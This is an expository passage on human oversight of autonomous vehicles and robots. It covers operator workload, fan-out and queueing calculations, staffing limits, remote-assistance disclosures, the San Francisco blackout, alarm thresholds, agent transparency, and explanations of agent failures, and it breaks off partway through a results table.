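*Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how one change can improve some parts of a job and harm another. Sixteen people in virtual reality headsets used a robotic arm to pick up rocks and put them on a platform. In one mode, they steered the arm with a joystick throughout. In the other, they looked at a rock or a spot on the platform and pressed a button to confirm it, and the arm did the rest.

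In some trials, participants also had to respond to spoken alerts every 8 to 15 seconds. They only had to acknowledge routine alerts, but for emergency alerts they had to press one button for "temperature high" and another for "oxygen low". Every participant worked in both modes.

| | Joystick | Gaze and button |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per rock | 47.7 s | 18.4 s |
| Raw TLX score | 32.5 | 18.3 |
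| Accuracy and speed on alerts | High | No detectable difference |
| Rocks placed correctly, large target | 144 of 144 | 144 of 144 |
| Rocks placed correctly, small target | 135 of 144 | 126 of 144 |

The gaze mode was much faster than the joystick and people found it much less demanding, but they did not respond to the alerts any better. They already answered nearly all of them correctly with the joystick, so there was little room for improvement. However, the alerts disrupted their work with the arm less in the gaze mode. On the large target, for example, emergency alerts added 20% to the time per rock with the joystick and 7% with gaze.

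On the small target, failures doubled from 9 with the joystick to 18 with gaze. The target was 10 centimetres wide, and with the joystick people could correct the arm's position until they released the rock. In the gaze mode, any error in the estimate of where they were looking became an error in placement. A mission planner who saw only the times and workload scores would have chosen gaze for everything.

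The workload scores can't show whether gaze was also less demanding on the small target, because participants rated each mode only once, after all 12 trials. A slight majority said they preferred the joystick for precise placement. The measured time saving may also be slightly too large, because the clock started when the person first moved the arm in the joystick mode, but only once the arm had reached its waiting position in the gaze mode. The simulator also gave the software the exact position of every rock, which a real robot would have to work out from its sensors.

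### Surgery over a bad connection

The same conditions can also rank differently on time, errors and workload. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh, 2026), 15 engineering students practised remote surgery in a simulator. They picked up small pegs with one instrument, passed them to another in mid-air and placed them on a pole. The researchers tested three ways of degrading the connection that carried the students' commands to the robot, each at three levels of severity. The video stayed clear throughout.

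| Connection | Average time per peg | Pegs transferred successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 22.1 s | 99% to 100% |
| Half of commands lost in short bursts | 36.2 s | 95.5% |
| Average delay of half a second | 47.9 s | 92.2% |
| Repeated outages of up to two seconds | 64.3 s | 97.7% |

The outages slowed the students most, but the delay caused more failures. During an outage the robot stands still, which wastes time but does little damage. With a delay it keeps moving on old commands, so the students overshot, and their instruments collided 26 times, compared with 13 with the outages. An engineer would fix the outages first to save time, or the delay first to reduce dropped pegs. There were only seven failures with the delay and two with the outages, so that difference could be partly chance.

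NASA-TLX ratings were only loosely related to the students' results. Completion time correlated with physical demand at 0.38, frustration at 0.37 and mental demand at 0.36. Even the highest of these means that differences in completion time account for only about 14% of the variation in the ratings, although the paper's summary calls its correlations strong. The real relationship may be stronger than these figures suggest, because the students gave one set of ratings for each type of fault, covering all three levels of severity. A single rating for both mild and severe delays can't closely match the completion times for either.

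The number of errors correlated at −0.40 with the students' ratings of their own performance. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the students were well aware of doing worse. That interpretation holds only if higher ratings meant better performance, but on the standard NASA-TLX they mean worse performance. Even if the scale was reversed in this study, the correlation is too weak for self-ratings to replace an error count.

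### Choosing between two interfaces

Suppose the delivery company has to choose between two interfaces. Operators correctly diagnose 92% of test events with interface A and 84% with interface B. B saves 15 seconds per event, and its average NASA-TLX score is 17 points lower. Over 1,000 events, B would save about 4.2 hours but lead to 80 more wrong diagnoses.

The company saves 4.2 hours of operator time but gets 80 extra wrong diagnoses, so it saves just over three minutes for each one. B saves time overall if a typical mistake takes less time than that to fix. For example, the vehicle might wait and ask again, and a second operator might resolve the problem in a minute. Eighty such mistakes would take up 1.3 of the 4.2 hours.

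Most mistakes have other costs, so it helps to use money. If an operator's time costs £30 an hour, B saves £125 per 1,000 events:

| Average cost of a wrong diagnosis | Cost of 80 more | Cheaper interface |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | £80 | B, by £45 |
| £5 | £400 | A, by £275 |
| £50 | £4,000 | A, by £3,875 |

The two interfaces break even when a mistake costs about £1.56. A single visit from a field worker would cost more than that, so A is the better choice unless nearly all the mistakes are trivial.

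The average cost depends on the kinds of mistakes operators make. If all 80 mistakes are needless delays to safe plans, at £1 each, B is the better choice. If 75 are needless delays and five are approvals of unsafe plans, at £500 each, the total is £2,575 and A is clearly better. Accuracy is 84% in both cases, so the company needs separate counts of misses and false alarms to make this decision. If it refuses to put a price on some mistakes, such as those that could injure someone, it can first set a minimum hit rate for hazards, then compare time and workload only between interfaces that reach it.

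There is no standard price for a 17-point reduction in workload, but the company can work out how much it would have to be worth to justify choosing B. At 15 events an hour, 1,000 events take about 67 hours of an operator's time. If mistakes cost £5 each, the reduction would have to be worth about £4 an hour, which is plausible if operators keep resigning because the job is exhausting. If mistakes cost £50 each, it would have to be worth £58 an hour, nearly twice what the operator's time costs.

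The time saved matters more when the vehicle can't wait. Suppose an answer is useless after 60 seconds, and 12% of the correct answers with A arrive too late, compared with 1% with B. Operators then give a correct answer in time for 81% of events with A and 83% with B, and B is also faster and easier. If the vehicle can stop safely, as most of the delivery vehicles can, late answers still count and A remains more accurate.

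The company also has to consider how uncertain the 8-point difference is. If it tested each interface on 100 separate events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 fewer mistakes per 1,000 events with B to 169 more. With 1,000 events each, the interval is about 52 to 108 more. When mistakes are expensive, the larger test is probably worth running before anyone switches to B.

The company might not have to use one interface for every request. In the lunar experiment, gaze control suited the large target and the joystick suited the small one. The company could use B for requests where a mistake would only cause a delay, and A for requests where a mistake could send a vehicle through a cordon. But the vehicle's software would have to sort the requests, and it sends them because it can't interpret the scene. If it misclassified a cordon as roadworks, the request would go to an operator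 using B, the less accurate interface.

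## Deciding how many systems one operator can oversee

Each of the four operators in the delivery control room covers about 10 vehicles. If a better interface lets operators handle every request faster, the company will want to know whether the same four people could cover 80 vehicles instead of 40. That depends on how often vehicles need help, how many need it at the same time and how long each request takes.

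### Time alone and time per request

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can handle before they start waiting too long for attention. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. Together they give the share of an operator's attention that one robot uses:

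attention per robot = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

Fan-out is how many of these shares fit into one operator's time:

fan-out = 1 / attention per robot = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a machine can run alone for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of handling, fan-out is 600/30 + 1, or 21. Handling the other 20 machines takes 600 seconds, so the operator returns to each machine just as its 10 minutes run out.

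Under the formula, doubling the time alone to 20 minutes raises fan-out to 41, and so does halving the handling time to 15 seconds. But Olsen and Goodrich warn that changing one time can affect the other. A robot that accepts instructions written in formal logic might run alone for longer, but writing them could take so much effort that the operator ends up worse off. A designer can also lengthen the time alone by making the robot drive more slowly, but that doesn't help a company deliver its parcels.

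Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of machines, because the operator has to remember more about each of them. If it rises from 30 to 45 seconds with a large fleet, fan-out falls from 21 to 14. A company that times its operators with five vehicles and puts the result into the formula will therefore overestimate fan-out.

Operators spend much of the interaction time thinking, which a click log doesn't record. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, avoided this problem by measuring how many robots a person could keep active and how long each robot stayed active, then calculating the interaction effort from those measurements. If an operator can keep 11 machines going and each runs alone for 10 minutes, the formula gives an interaction time of 60 seconds. If the log shows only 30 seconds of activity per request, the operator is probably spending the other 30 working out which machine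 needs help and why.

### Adding the wait

A fan-out of 21 leaves the operator no spare time at all, and it works only if the machines need help one after another. In practice two machines will sometimes need help together, and one of them has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time to the formula:

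fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With a 30-second wait per event, equal to the handling time, the number of machines one operator can oversee in the earlier example falls from 21 to 600/(30 + 30) + 1, or 11.

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting in an experiment where 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated military drones. The drones flew themselves to their targets, but the participants had to change the plans in response to unexpected events. Each person did one half-hour session with seven events and another with 13.

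Unnoticed problems caused the most delay, averaging 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing and 82 seconds for handling. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was smallest with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired automatically unless the participant objected within 30 seconds.

A version with less automation did surprisingly badly. It highlighted busy periods in the next 15 minutes and suggested ways to spread out the work. Participants became so absorbed in improving the future schedule that they missed drones that needed help at that moment.

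Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The measure of unnoticed problems is also uncertain, because Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed when the participant was doing nothing while a drone needed attention, and someone silently studying the map would have looked the same. They describe even the reduced fan-out as an upper limit rather than a prediction.

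This kind of delay should be much shorter in remote assistance, where the vehicle sends an alert, at least for problems that the software detects. In jobs without reliable alerts, such as watching camera feeds from several robots, the delay could be the main limit on how many machines one person can oversee.

### Why an average load misleads

The formula takes a single figure for waiting time, but waiting depends on how busy the operator is. Utilisation is the share of working time that an operator spends handling events. Queueing theory shows how quickly waits grow with it. In the simplest model, one operator takes requests in order, the requests arrive at random and independently of one another, and most are short but a few are long. The average wait before handling starts is then:

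mean wait = handling time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

With an average handling time of 30 seconds, this gives:

| Utilisation | Mean wait | Requests that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 s | 18% |
| 70% | 70 s | 38% |
| 80% | 120 s | 54% |
| 90% | 270 s | 74% |
| 95% | 570 s | 86% |

An operator who is busy 90% of the time has six free minutes in every hour, but vehicles still have to wait because requests bunch together by chance. With so little spare time, the operator takes a long while to clear each bunch, and vehicles that send requests in the meantime join the back of the queue. If requests arrived exactly 33 seconds apart and each took exactly 30 seconds, no vehicle would wait.

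The same model explains the fan-out of 11. Eleven machines, each with a cycle of 660 seconds including the wait, together need 330 seconds of handling per cycle, so the operator is busy half the time. At 50% utilisation, the mean wait is 30 seconds, the figure used in the formula.

The model slightly overestimates the waits for a small fleet because it ignores the fact that a machine already waiting can't send another request. After correcting for this, the average wait would be about 23 seconds with 11 machines. With 21 machines, the average wait would be about 95 seconds and the operator would be busy 87% of the time. Four or more machines would need attention at once about 4% of the time with 11 machines, but 46% of the time with 21.

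Sharing a queue shortens waits. If four operators each handle a separate set of vehicles and are busy 90% of the time, the average wait is 270 seconds. If all four take requests from the same queue, it falls to about 59 seconds, because no vehicle waits for one operator while another is free. With 70 operators sharing a queue and equally busy, the average wait would be only a second or two. Large companies can therefore keep their operators much busier than small ones can, provided any operator can take any request and the requests are independent.

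### How busy is too busy

Leaving operators some spare time helps prevent errors as well as long queues. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies, including one by Cummings, in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Many researchers now use 70% as a limit when planning how many people a control room needs.

Very busy operators also seem to get slower at turning to the next problem. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) studied 74 people who supervised a mixed group of simulated uncrewed vehicles. Higher utilisation went with longer delays in attending to vehicles, and a computer model that included this link predicted the results better than one that left it out. The table's waits come from a simple queue in which operators work equally efficiently however busy they are,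 so the true waits at 90% utilisation are probably longer.

In *Concepts of Operations for Autonomous Vehicle Dispatch Operations*, Cummings, Li and colleagues (2020) applied the limit to a regional centre that coordinates road maintenance and emergencies. They simulated its shifts 2,000 times for each scenario, with and without extra tasks from self-driving vehicles. Even a few new tasks would probably overload a single dispatcher on an ordinary day. Adding a second dispatcher would solve that but create a risk of boredom. The results suggested that the two should share all the tasks rather than specialise. Slides about the study from Duke University (2021) link utilisation above 70% to a higher risk of human error.

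The 70% utilisation limit is useful for planning, but the evidence for using it as a safety standard is weak. It comes largely from simulated military and dispatch work, and nothing in it suggests that performance drops sharply at 70%. Cummings and Mitchell themselves call utilisation a gross measure because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of work. An operator who spends 40% of an hour on difficult diagnoses could make more mistakes than one who spends 75% of it checking whether cabins are clean.

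Utilisation also depends on what counts as work. If an operator has to watch camera feeds between requests, utilisation calculated only from logged requests may be 20% even though the operator never rests. An average over a shift can also hide hours spent above the limit. An operator who is fully occupied for two hours and half occupied for the other six averages 62.5%, which is under the limit.

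Researchers sometimes treat utilisation below about 30% as a problem too, reasoning that people with little to do stop paying attention. The evidence for this is less consistent. In an experiment with long, quiet missions, performance did not necessarily suffer, and participants given different small amounts of work tended to end up about equally busy.

### Several requests at once

In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested how people handle simultaneous requests for help from several cars. They built a simulator in which self-driving cars approached road works that they could not pass alone. Twenty-three people aged 18 to 28, none with experience of remote control, guided the cars through using a mouse and a single screen. One to four requests arrived at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to resolve them all. The researchers stopped at four because pilot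 tests had shown that four was already very demanding.

Participants guided the cars by dragging the mouse to draw a route, clicking a series of points for the car to follow, or choosing from routes that the software suggested. If they didn't zoom out, they needed at least ten drawn sections, seven sets of points or three choices of route to get a car through the road works. The cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions. Each participant tried all 12 combinations once.

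Participants missed more requests as the number of requests increased, and the rise was much steeper when they had to draw the routes. Neglected time, the average time a stopped car went without the instructions it needed, followed the same pattern. It was longest and varied most between people with four requests. At every number of requests, neglected time was shortest when participants chose a suggested route.

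Average NASA-TLX scores, on a 20-point scale, were 5.5 with one request, 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. The largest increase came with the second request. The method of setting a route mattered about as much as the number of requests, with average scores of 6.1 for choosing a route and 9.7 for drawing one. Participants with several requests spent only a few per cent of their time looking at the list of waiting cars, which suggests they knew little about what was in the queue while they worked.

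The time limit partly explains the increase in missed requests. Four requests in 120 seconds leave an average of 30 seconds each, so people would have missed more even if they had handled each one just as efficiently. The experiment is better evidence for comparing the three methods, since all had the same time limit. It supports the fan-out formula's emphasis on interaction time, because people using the method that needed the fewest inputs also coped best with extra cars.

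Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be reasonable. They narrow this to two on the grounds that participants were most satisfied with two, but two requests scored worse than one on their satisfaction scale, where lower scores are better. Satisfaction would be a poor basis for a staffing limit in any case.

The suggested routes always included a good one, so the experiment doesn't show whether people overseeing four cars would still notice a bad suggestion. Missing a bad suggestion is the more dangerous kind of failure, and extra vehicles could make it more likely, much as they made late takeovers more common in the Norwegian ferry simulator. The participants were also fresh and had no connection delays, and Colley and colleagues describe their results as a best case.

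These numbers refer to simultaneous requests, not fleet size. Three requests at once could come from three cars that all need constant help, or from a fleet of hundreds that rarely need help.

### Fleet ratios at Waymo and Baemin

In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 cars and about 70 agents on duty, or about 43 cars per agent. But the agents work from a shared pool, so none of them was looking after 43 cars. Some cars would have been charging or parked at any given moment.

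The 70 agents don't all do the same work either. Some are on an emergency team that deals with collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing, which can take far longer than answering a question about traffic cones. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo says that it plans staffing from the number of requests by city and time of day, and that requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved. The ratio of cars to agents will therefore rise over time even if each agent stays just as busy.

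Calculating the load per agent requires knowing how many requests the cars send, which Waymo keeps confidential, and how long agents spend on them. Waymo provides 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour. If each ride led to one request that took 30 seconds, the work would occupy 20 of the 70 agents, a utilisation of 28%. If each ride led to three such requests, utilisation would be 85%, and the published ratio is compatible with either figure.

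The South Korean food delivery company Baemin reported that one person can now oversee more than 20 delivery robots in Seoul, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025 (Lee, 2026, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*). Interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their original level. Operators used to watch every robot continuously, but now receive a specific task only when a robot needs help.

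The fan-out formula gives a rough idea of how much each change contributed. If a robot can go eight times as long between interventions and each one takes as long as before, a fan-out of two becomes nine and a fan-out of three becomes 17. Both are below 20, so the end of continuous watching probably accounts for part of the increase. It may account for most of it, since the original limit could have been how many video feeds a person can follow rather than how often the robots needed help.

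The company's whole fleet in the area is just over 20 robots, so the figure means that one person can cover all of them, but it isn't evidence that an operator could cover 40. The 99.2% is a share of distance, which is a poor measure of the operator's time because a robot waiting ten minutes at a kerb for help adds nothing to the distance.

With Baemin's change, an operator who no longer watches the robots has almost no chance of noticing a hazard that the software missed, and the reported figures can't measure that risk.

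### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and police had to direct traffic at some junctions.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They can usually do this alone, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and that they had worked during smaller power cuts. In this larger one, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. Requests for confirmation spiked, a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

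On a normal day, requests arrive independently, since unusual cones in one district don't affect whether a car elsewhere meets a blocked lane. A large pool of agents can absorb the small bunches of requests that occur by chance. The blackout gave many cars the same problem within a short time, so a large pool offered little protection. If 1,500 cars each sent a single 30-second request at the same moment, and 70 agents worked only on those requests, the last car would still wait almost 11 minutes. It might then need help again at the next junction.

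The consequences came out at a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's emergency workers moved at least two of the cars. One or more cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

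The surge also slowed Waymo's responses on its telephone line for emergency workers. City officials told the hearing that one response took almost an hour. The blackout therefore left more cars stuck and made it harder to get them moved.

Stopping to wait for help is normally sensible for a single car, but when hundreds of cars stop at junctions during an emergency, the delay becomes dangerous. A company won't discover this if it tests the fallback on only one vehicle at a time.

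Waymo eventually suspended the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since given the cars more information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests. It also told the hearing that it had increased training for its emergency line and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It would not tell the supervisors how many remote operators it has, how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

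Cutting the number of requests is probably more effective than hiring enough agents for a rare disaster, when most of them would have nothing to do on other days. But the requests existed because Waymo wanted a person to check the software's decision. Removing them makes the cars rely more on their software at dark junctions, where other drivers may also be confused. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the agents' answers prevented a mistake, which Waymo hasn't disclosed.

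### What companies disclose and what the law requires

Senator Markey's questions to seven companies produced little of the information needed to judge their staffing. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) found that all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need assistance. Markey called this a stunning lack of transparency, asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate, and was preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

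May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, reasonably argued for withholding the figures because companies count requests differently, so comparisons could mislead. A company whose cars request help even when uncertainty is slight will have more requests than one whose cars keep driving, and it may well be safer. This is a reason not to rank companies by request rate, but it doesn't apply to how busy agents are in the worst hour of the month or how long it takes to answer the slowest 1% of requests. A regulator could ask for those figures instead.

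Most of the companies did disclose the delay on their connections, in some cases only after further questions:

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

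The Markey report treats this variation as a safety problem. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established a similar threshold for remote assistance. A half-second delay adds less than 2% to a 30-second request for advice, whereas raising utilisation from 50% to 90% adds four minutes to the average wait. The report also raises the possibility that an outdated picture contributed to the wrong answer about the Austin school bus, but there is no evidence yet that it did.

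According to the Markey report, the United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, so there is no federal limit on the number of vehicles per operator. Some other countries set one. In 2023 China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines that require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. These rules change often, and states and cities may add their own, so a company has to check the current rules wherever it operates.

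A fixed ratio is easy for an inspector to check, but it is the same for a taxi that needs help every ten minutes and one that needs it once a day. A company that makes its vehicles more independent still can't assign more of them to each operator. A limit on waiting times or utilisation would avoid these problems, but the regulator would have to rely on the company's own records or audit them.

### Choosing a number

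The delivery company can work out a starting point from its own records. Its 40 vehicles send 60 requests an hour, so each one asks for help about every 40 minutes. If handling a request takes one minute on average, including the time the operator spends checking that the vehicle has moved off, each vehicle runs alone for about 39 minutes between requests. The basic fan-out formula then gives 40 vehicles per operator. By that figure, one person could run the whole control room, but they would have no free time and the queue would keep growing.

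Keeping utilisation to 70% lowers the number to 28. But this uses the average rate of requests, and the company also has to get through a bad hour. If a storm doubles the number of requests from each vehicle, the figures are:

| Vehicles per operator | Utilisation in an ordinary hour | Utilisation in a storm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 50% |
| 14 | 35% | 70% |
| 20 | 50% | 100% |
| 28 | 70% | 140% |

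At 140% utilisation, each operator would receive 84 requests an hour but could handle only 60, leaving 24 vehicles waiting at the end of the hour. To keep utilisation to 70% during the storm, each operator can oversee at most 14 vehicles. The company could therefore expand from 40 vehicles to 56 with the same four operators, but not to 80. Even 56 may be too many, because requests probably take longer to handle when snow covers the cameras.

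The four operators can't all be at their desks for the whole shift either. Agents at May Mobility take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work and half an hour for lunch, a total of 80 minutes a day. If the delivery company does the same, it has to plan for three operators at the busiest times or schedule breaks outside those times. Three operators with 14 vehicles each can oversee 42, hardly more than the company has now.

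Interface B, which saved 15 seconds per event in the earlier comparison, would cut the handling time to 45 seconds and raise the storm limit from 14 vehicles to 18. The company has to weigh that gain against accuracy, because Interface B also led to 80 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 events. An operator with more vehicles would also handle more events, which would further increase the number of mistakes per shift.

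None of these calculations includes accuracy, so the company should test the number before adopting it. It can give operators requests from 10, 14 and 18 vehicles in the simulator, at both the ordinary rate and the storm rate, with the same share of unsafe plans each time. If operators catch 95% of the unsafe plans with 10 vehicles and 85% with 14, 14 is too many, even if no vehicle waits long and nobody reports a high workload. The test should also include cases where several vehicles meet the same problem at once, since that is when operators are most likely to approve a plan after a brief look.

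Finally, the company needs a rule for what happens when requests exceed the number it planned for. Zoox, a robotaxi company, told Senator Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its operators are in real time and can bring in more of them, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers. Taking vehicles out of service works best if it starts before a backlog forms, because those already on the road will keep sending requests until they have somewhere to park.

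## Choosing alarms, explanations and automation

The delivery company could also help its operators by adding an alarm, showing the software's reasons for a plan, explaining faults or letting the vehicle act by itself while the operator catches up. Most of this help comes from the same sensors and software that produced the request, so it is most likely to be wrong when the vehicle has misread the scene.

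### Where to set an alarm

An alarm goes off when a measure of how unusual things are crosses a threshold. Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics*, describe AURA, a system that does this for a small underwater robot. A simulated copy of the robot receives the same commands as the real one, and the software compares the two. The copy is never perfect, so AURA first learns how the readings normally vary, then combines the current ones into a single number:

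d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current readings, μ is their normal averages, and Σ describes how much they normally vary, both separately and together. If two readings vary independently, d² is the sum of their squared distances from normal, measured in standard deviations. A heading 3 standard deviations off and a speed 2 off give d² = 9 + 4 = 13. When nothing is wrong, d² for two such readings exceeds 13.8 about once in 1,000 checks, so an alarm with that threshold would not sound in this example.

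Software that checks 40 vehicles every second makes 144,000 checks an hour. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 checks, readings would cross the threshold about 144 times an hour with nothing wrong. Consecutive readings are similar, so many of these crossings would merge into single alarms, but operators would still get far too many.

AURA updates its averages to allow for slow changes in normal conditions, such as a shifting current, and leaves out periods with confirmed faults. But a fault that develops slowly, such as weed gathering on a propeller, could become part of what the software treats as normal.

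A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more hazards. Suppose the delivery company adds software that looks for hazards the vehicles haven't flagged. In ten hours it checks 10,000 ordinary scenes and 20 hazardous ones, and its danger scores for the hazardous scenes average three standard deviations higher (a d′ of 3). If an operator needs 30 seconds to check each alarm, three possible thresholds give these results:

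| | Low threshold | Medium threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected, out of 20 | 19 | 14 | 10 |
| False alarms | 668 | 62 | 13 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 3% | 18% | 43% |
| Operator time | 5.7 hours | 38 minutes | 12 minutes |

The low threshold detects almost every hazard, but operators may stop responding to its alarms. In experiments in the 1990s, the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If the delivery operators did the same, they would act on the most hazards with the high threshold, about 4 of the 10 detected, compared with about 2.5 of 14 with the medium threshold and 0.5 of 19 with the low one.

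Trained operators may not behave so mechanically, especially if an alarm is quick to check. The company could have each alarm open the relevant camera footage at the moment that triggered it. It could also use two thresholds, a lower one that places a silent marker on the map and a higher one that plays a sound. Operators could then ignore a marker while busy without learning to ignore the sound.

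A flood of alarms is a separate problem, because every alarm in it may be true. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, operators received 275 alarms in under 11 minutes. An American industry standard treats more than ten alarms per operator in ten minutes as a flood. The delivery operators normally receive two or three requests in ten minutes, but they could easily receive more than ten if a power cut stopped many vehicles at once.

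Grouping alarms by cause reduces alarm floods. If 20 vehicles stop at dark traffic lights, the operator could receive a single alert about a power cut, with the vehicles listed below it. However, the group alert could hide a second problem with one of the vehicles, such as a wheel stuck against a kerb. The software should take a vehicle out of the group if it doesn't move off when the others do.

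### Showing the system's reasoning

Operators can check a system's plan more easily if the system shows what the plan is based on. Researchers call this transparency. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles on military missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. The display showed the basic plan alone, the plan with the agent's reasoning, or the plan with the agent's reasoning, its predictions and how uncertain they were.

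The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Participants made better choices as the display showed more information, and neither their workload nor their response times increased. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which transparency also improved performance but raised workload and slowed responses.

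The participants had information that the agent lacked, so they could check its reasons against what they knew. Similarly, an operator who knows about a police cordon can see that the software's reasons for passing a lorry don't mention the cordon. The reasons might help less when the operator has only the camera images that the software has already misread. The agent was also wrong often enough for people to expect mistakes, whereas only one in ten of the delivery vehicles' plans is unsafe.

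Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with the task and with how well the display integrated the extra information. A panel of reasons in a corner of the screen gives operators more to read, while an outline around a lorry that the software has classified as parked puts the reason where they are already looking.

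More information can also make people worse at judging an agent's plan, and too much explanation may be no better than none. In an experiment reported in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants guided a military convoy with help from an agent that suggested route changes. Participants were less likely to accept a bad suggestion when they could see the agent's reasons, but they became more likely to accept one again when the display added further details that were hard to interpret.

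Greater trust isn't necessarily a benefit either. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which operators' trust rose as agents revealed more, but did not rise further when the display included uncertainty. That may be desirable, because showing uncertainty should make people more cautious about some plans. For the lorry, a useful display might show the plan, one reason for it ("stationary for 40 seconds") and one doubt ("may be in a queue"), so that the operator knows what to look for.

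### Using vibration

Operators who watch several camera feeds may have little visual attention left for another warning on the screen. According to the theory that Yeh and Wickens tested, a warning through another sense should interfere less. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried this with a vest that can vibrate at 40 points on the body.

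Eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University in England monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone. About ten seconds into each trial, a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles approached. Participants watched camera views, felt a one-second vibration for each approaching vehicle with the screens off, or had both views and vibrations. The position of each vibration indicated the hazard's direction, which for the drone could include above or below. Each vibration stayed at a single point because sweeping patterns had confused people in pilot tests with several hazards.

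After every trial, participants rated their situation awareness and completed the NASA-TLX. The workload scores here are on a much shorter scale than the usual 0 to 100:

| | Cameras only | Vibration only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Awareness was significantly higher with vibration, whether or not the cameras were on, and workload did not differ significantly, but people rated both themselves. The awareness score adds people's ratings of their understanding and available attention, then subtracts their rating of the situation's demands. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which such scores were more closely related to confidence than to what people knew.

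Participants also reported how many vehicles were approaching, from where and in what order, and pressed a button when they were ready to answer. The paper gives no results for the accuracy or speed of these reports, so it doesn't show that the vest helped anyone find a hazard sooner or more reliably. The ratings with the screens off need particular caution, because people who could see nothing felt more aware than those with cameras, even though they couldn't tell a van from a cyclist by vibration.

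The experiment is also weak evidence that vibration adds no workload, because with only 18 participants it could easily have missed a small increase. The comparison favoured the vest too, because the simulator gave it the correct direction of every hazard, while people with only cameras got no directional cue. An arrow on the screen might have helped just as much. A control room considering a vest should compare it with an arrow and a spoken warning, and count the hazards operators find with each.

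### Explaining a fault

Some software goes beyond giving reasons for a plan and diagnoses what went wrong. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, tested such explanations with 20 people who had to work out why an AI agent had failed to write a working program. Ten were software developers, and ten had non-technical jobs such as design. Each person saw three failures: one with only the agent's raw log, one with the log and an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one with a structured explanation that included a diagram of the agent's steps.

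| | Raw log | Chatbot explanation | Structured explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to understand, technical group | 8.4 min | 5.2 min | 3.0 min |
| Root cause correct, technical group | 42% | 68% | 89% |
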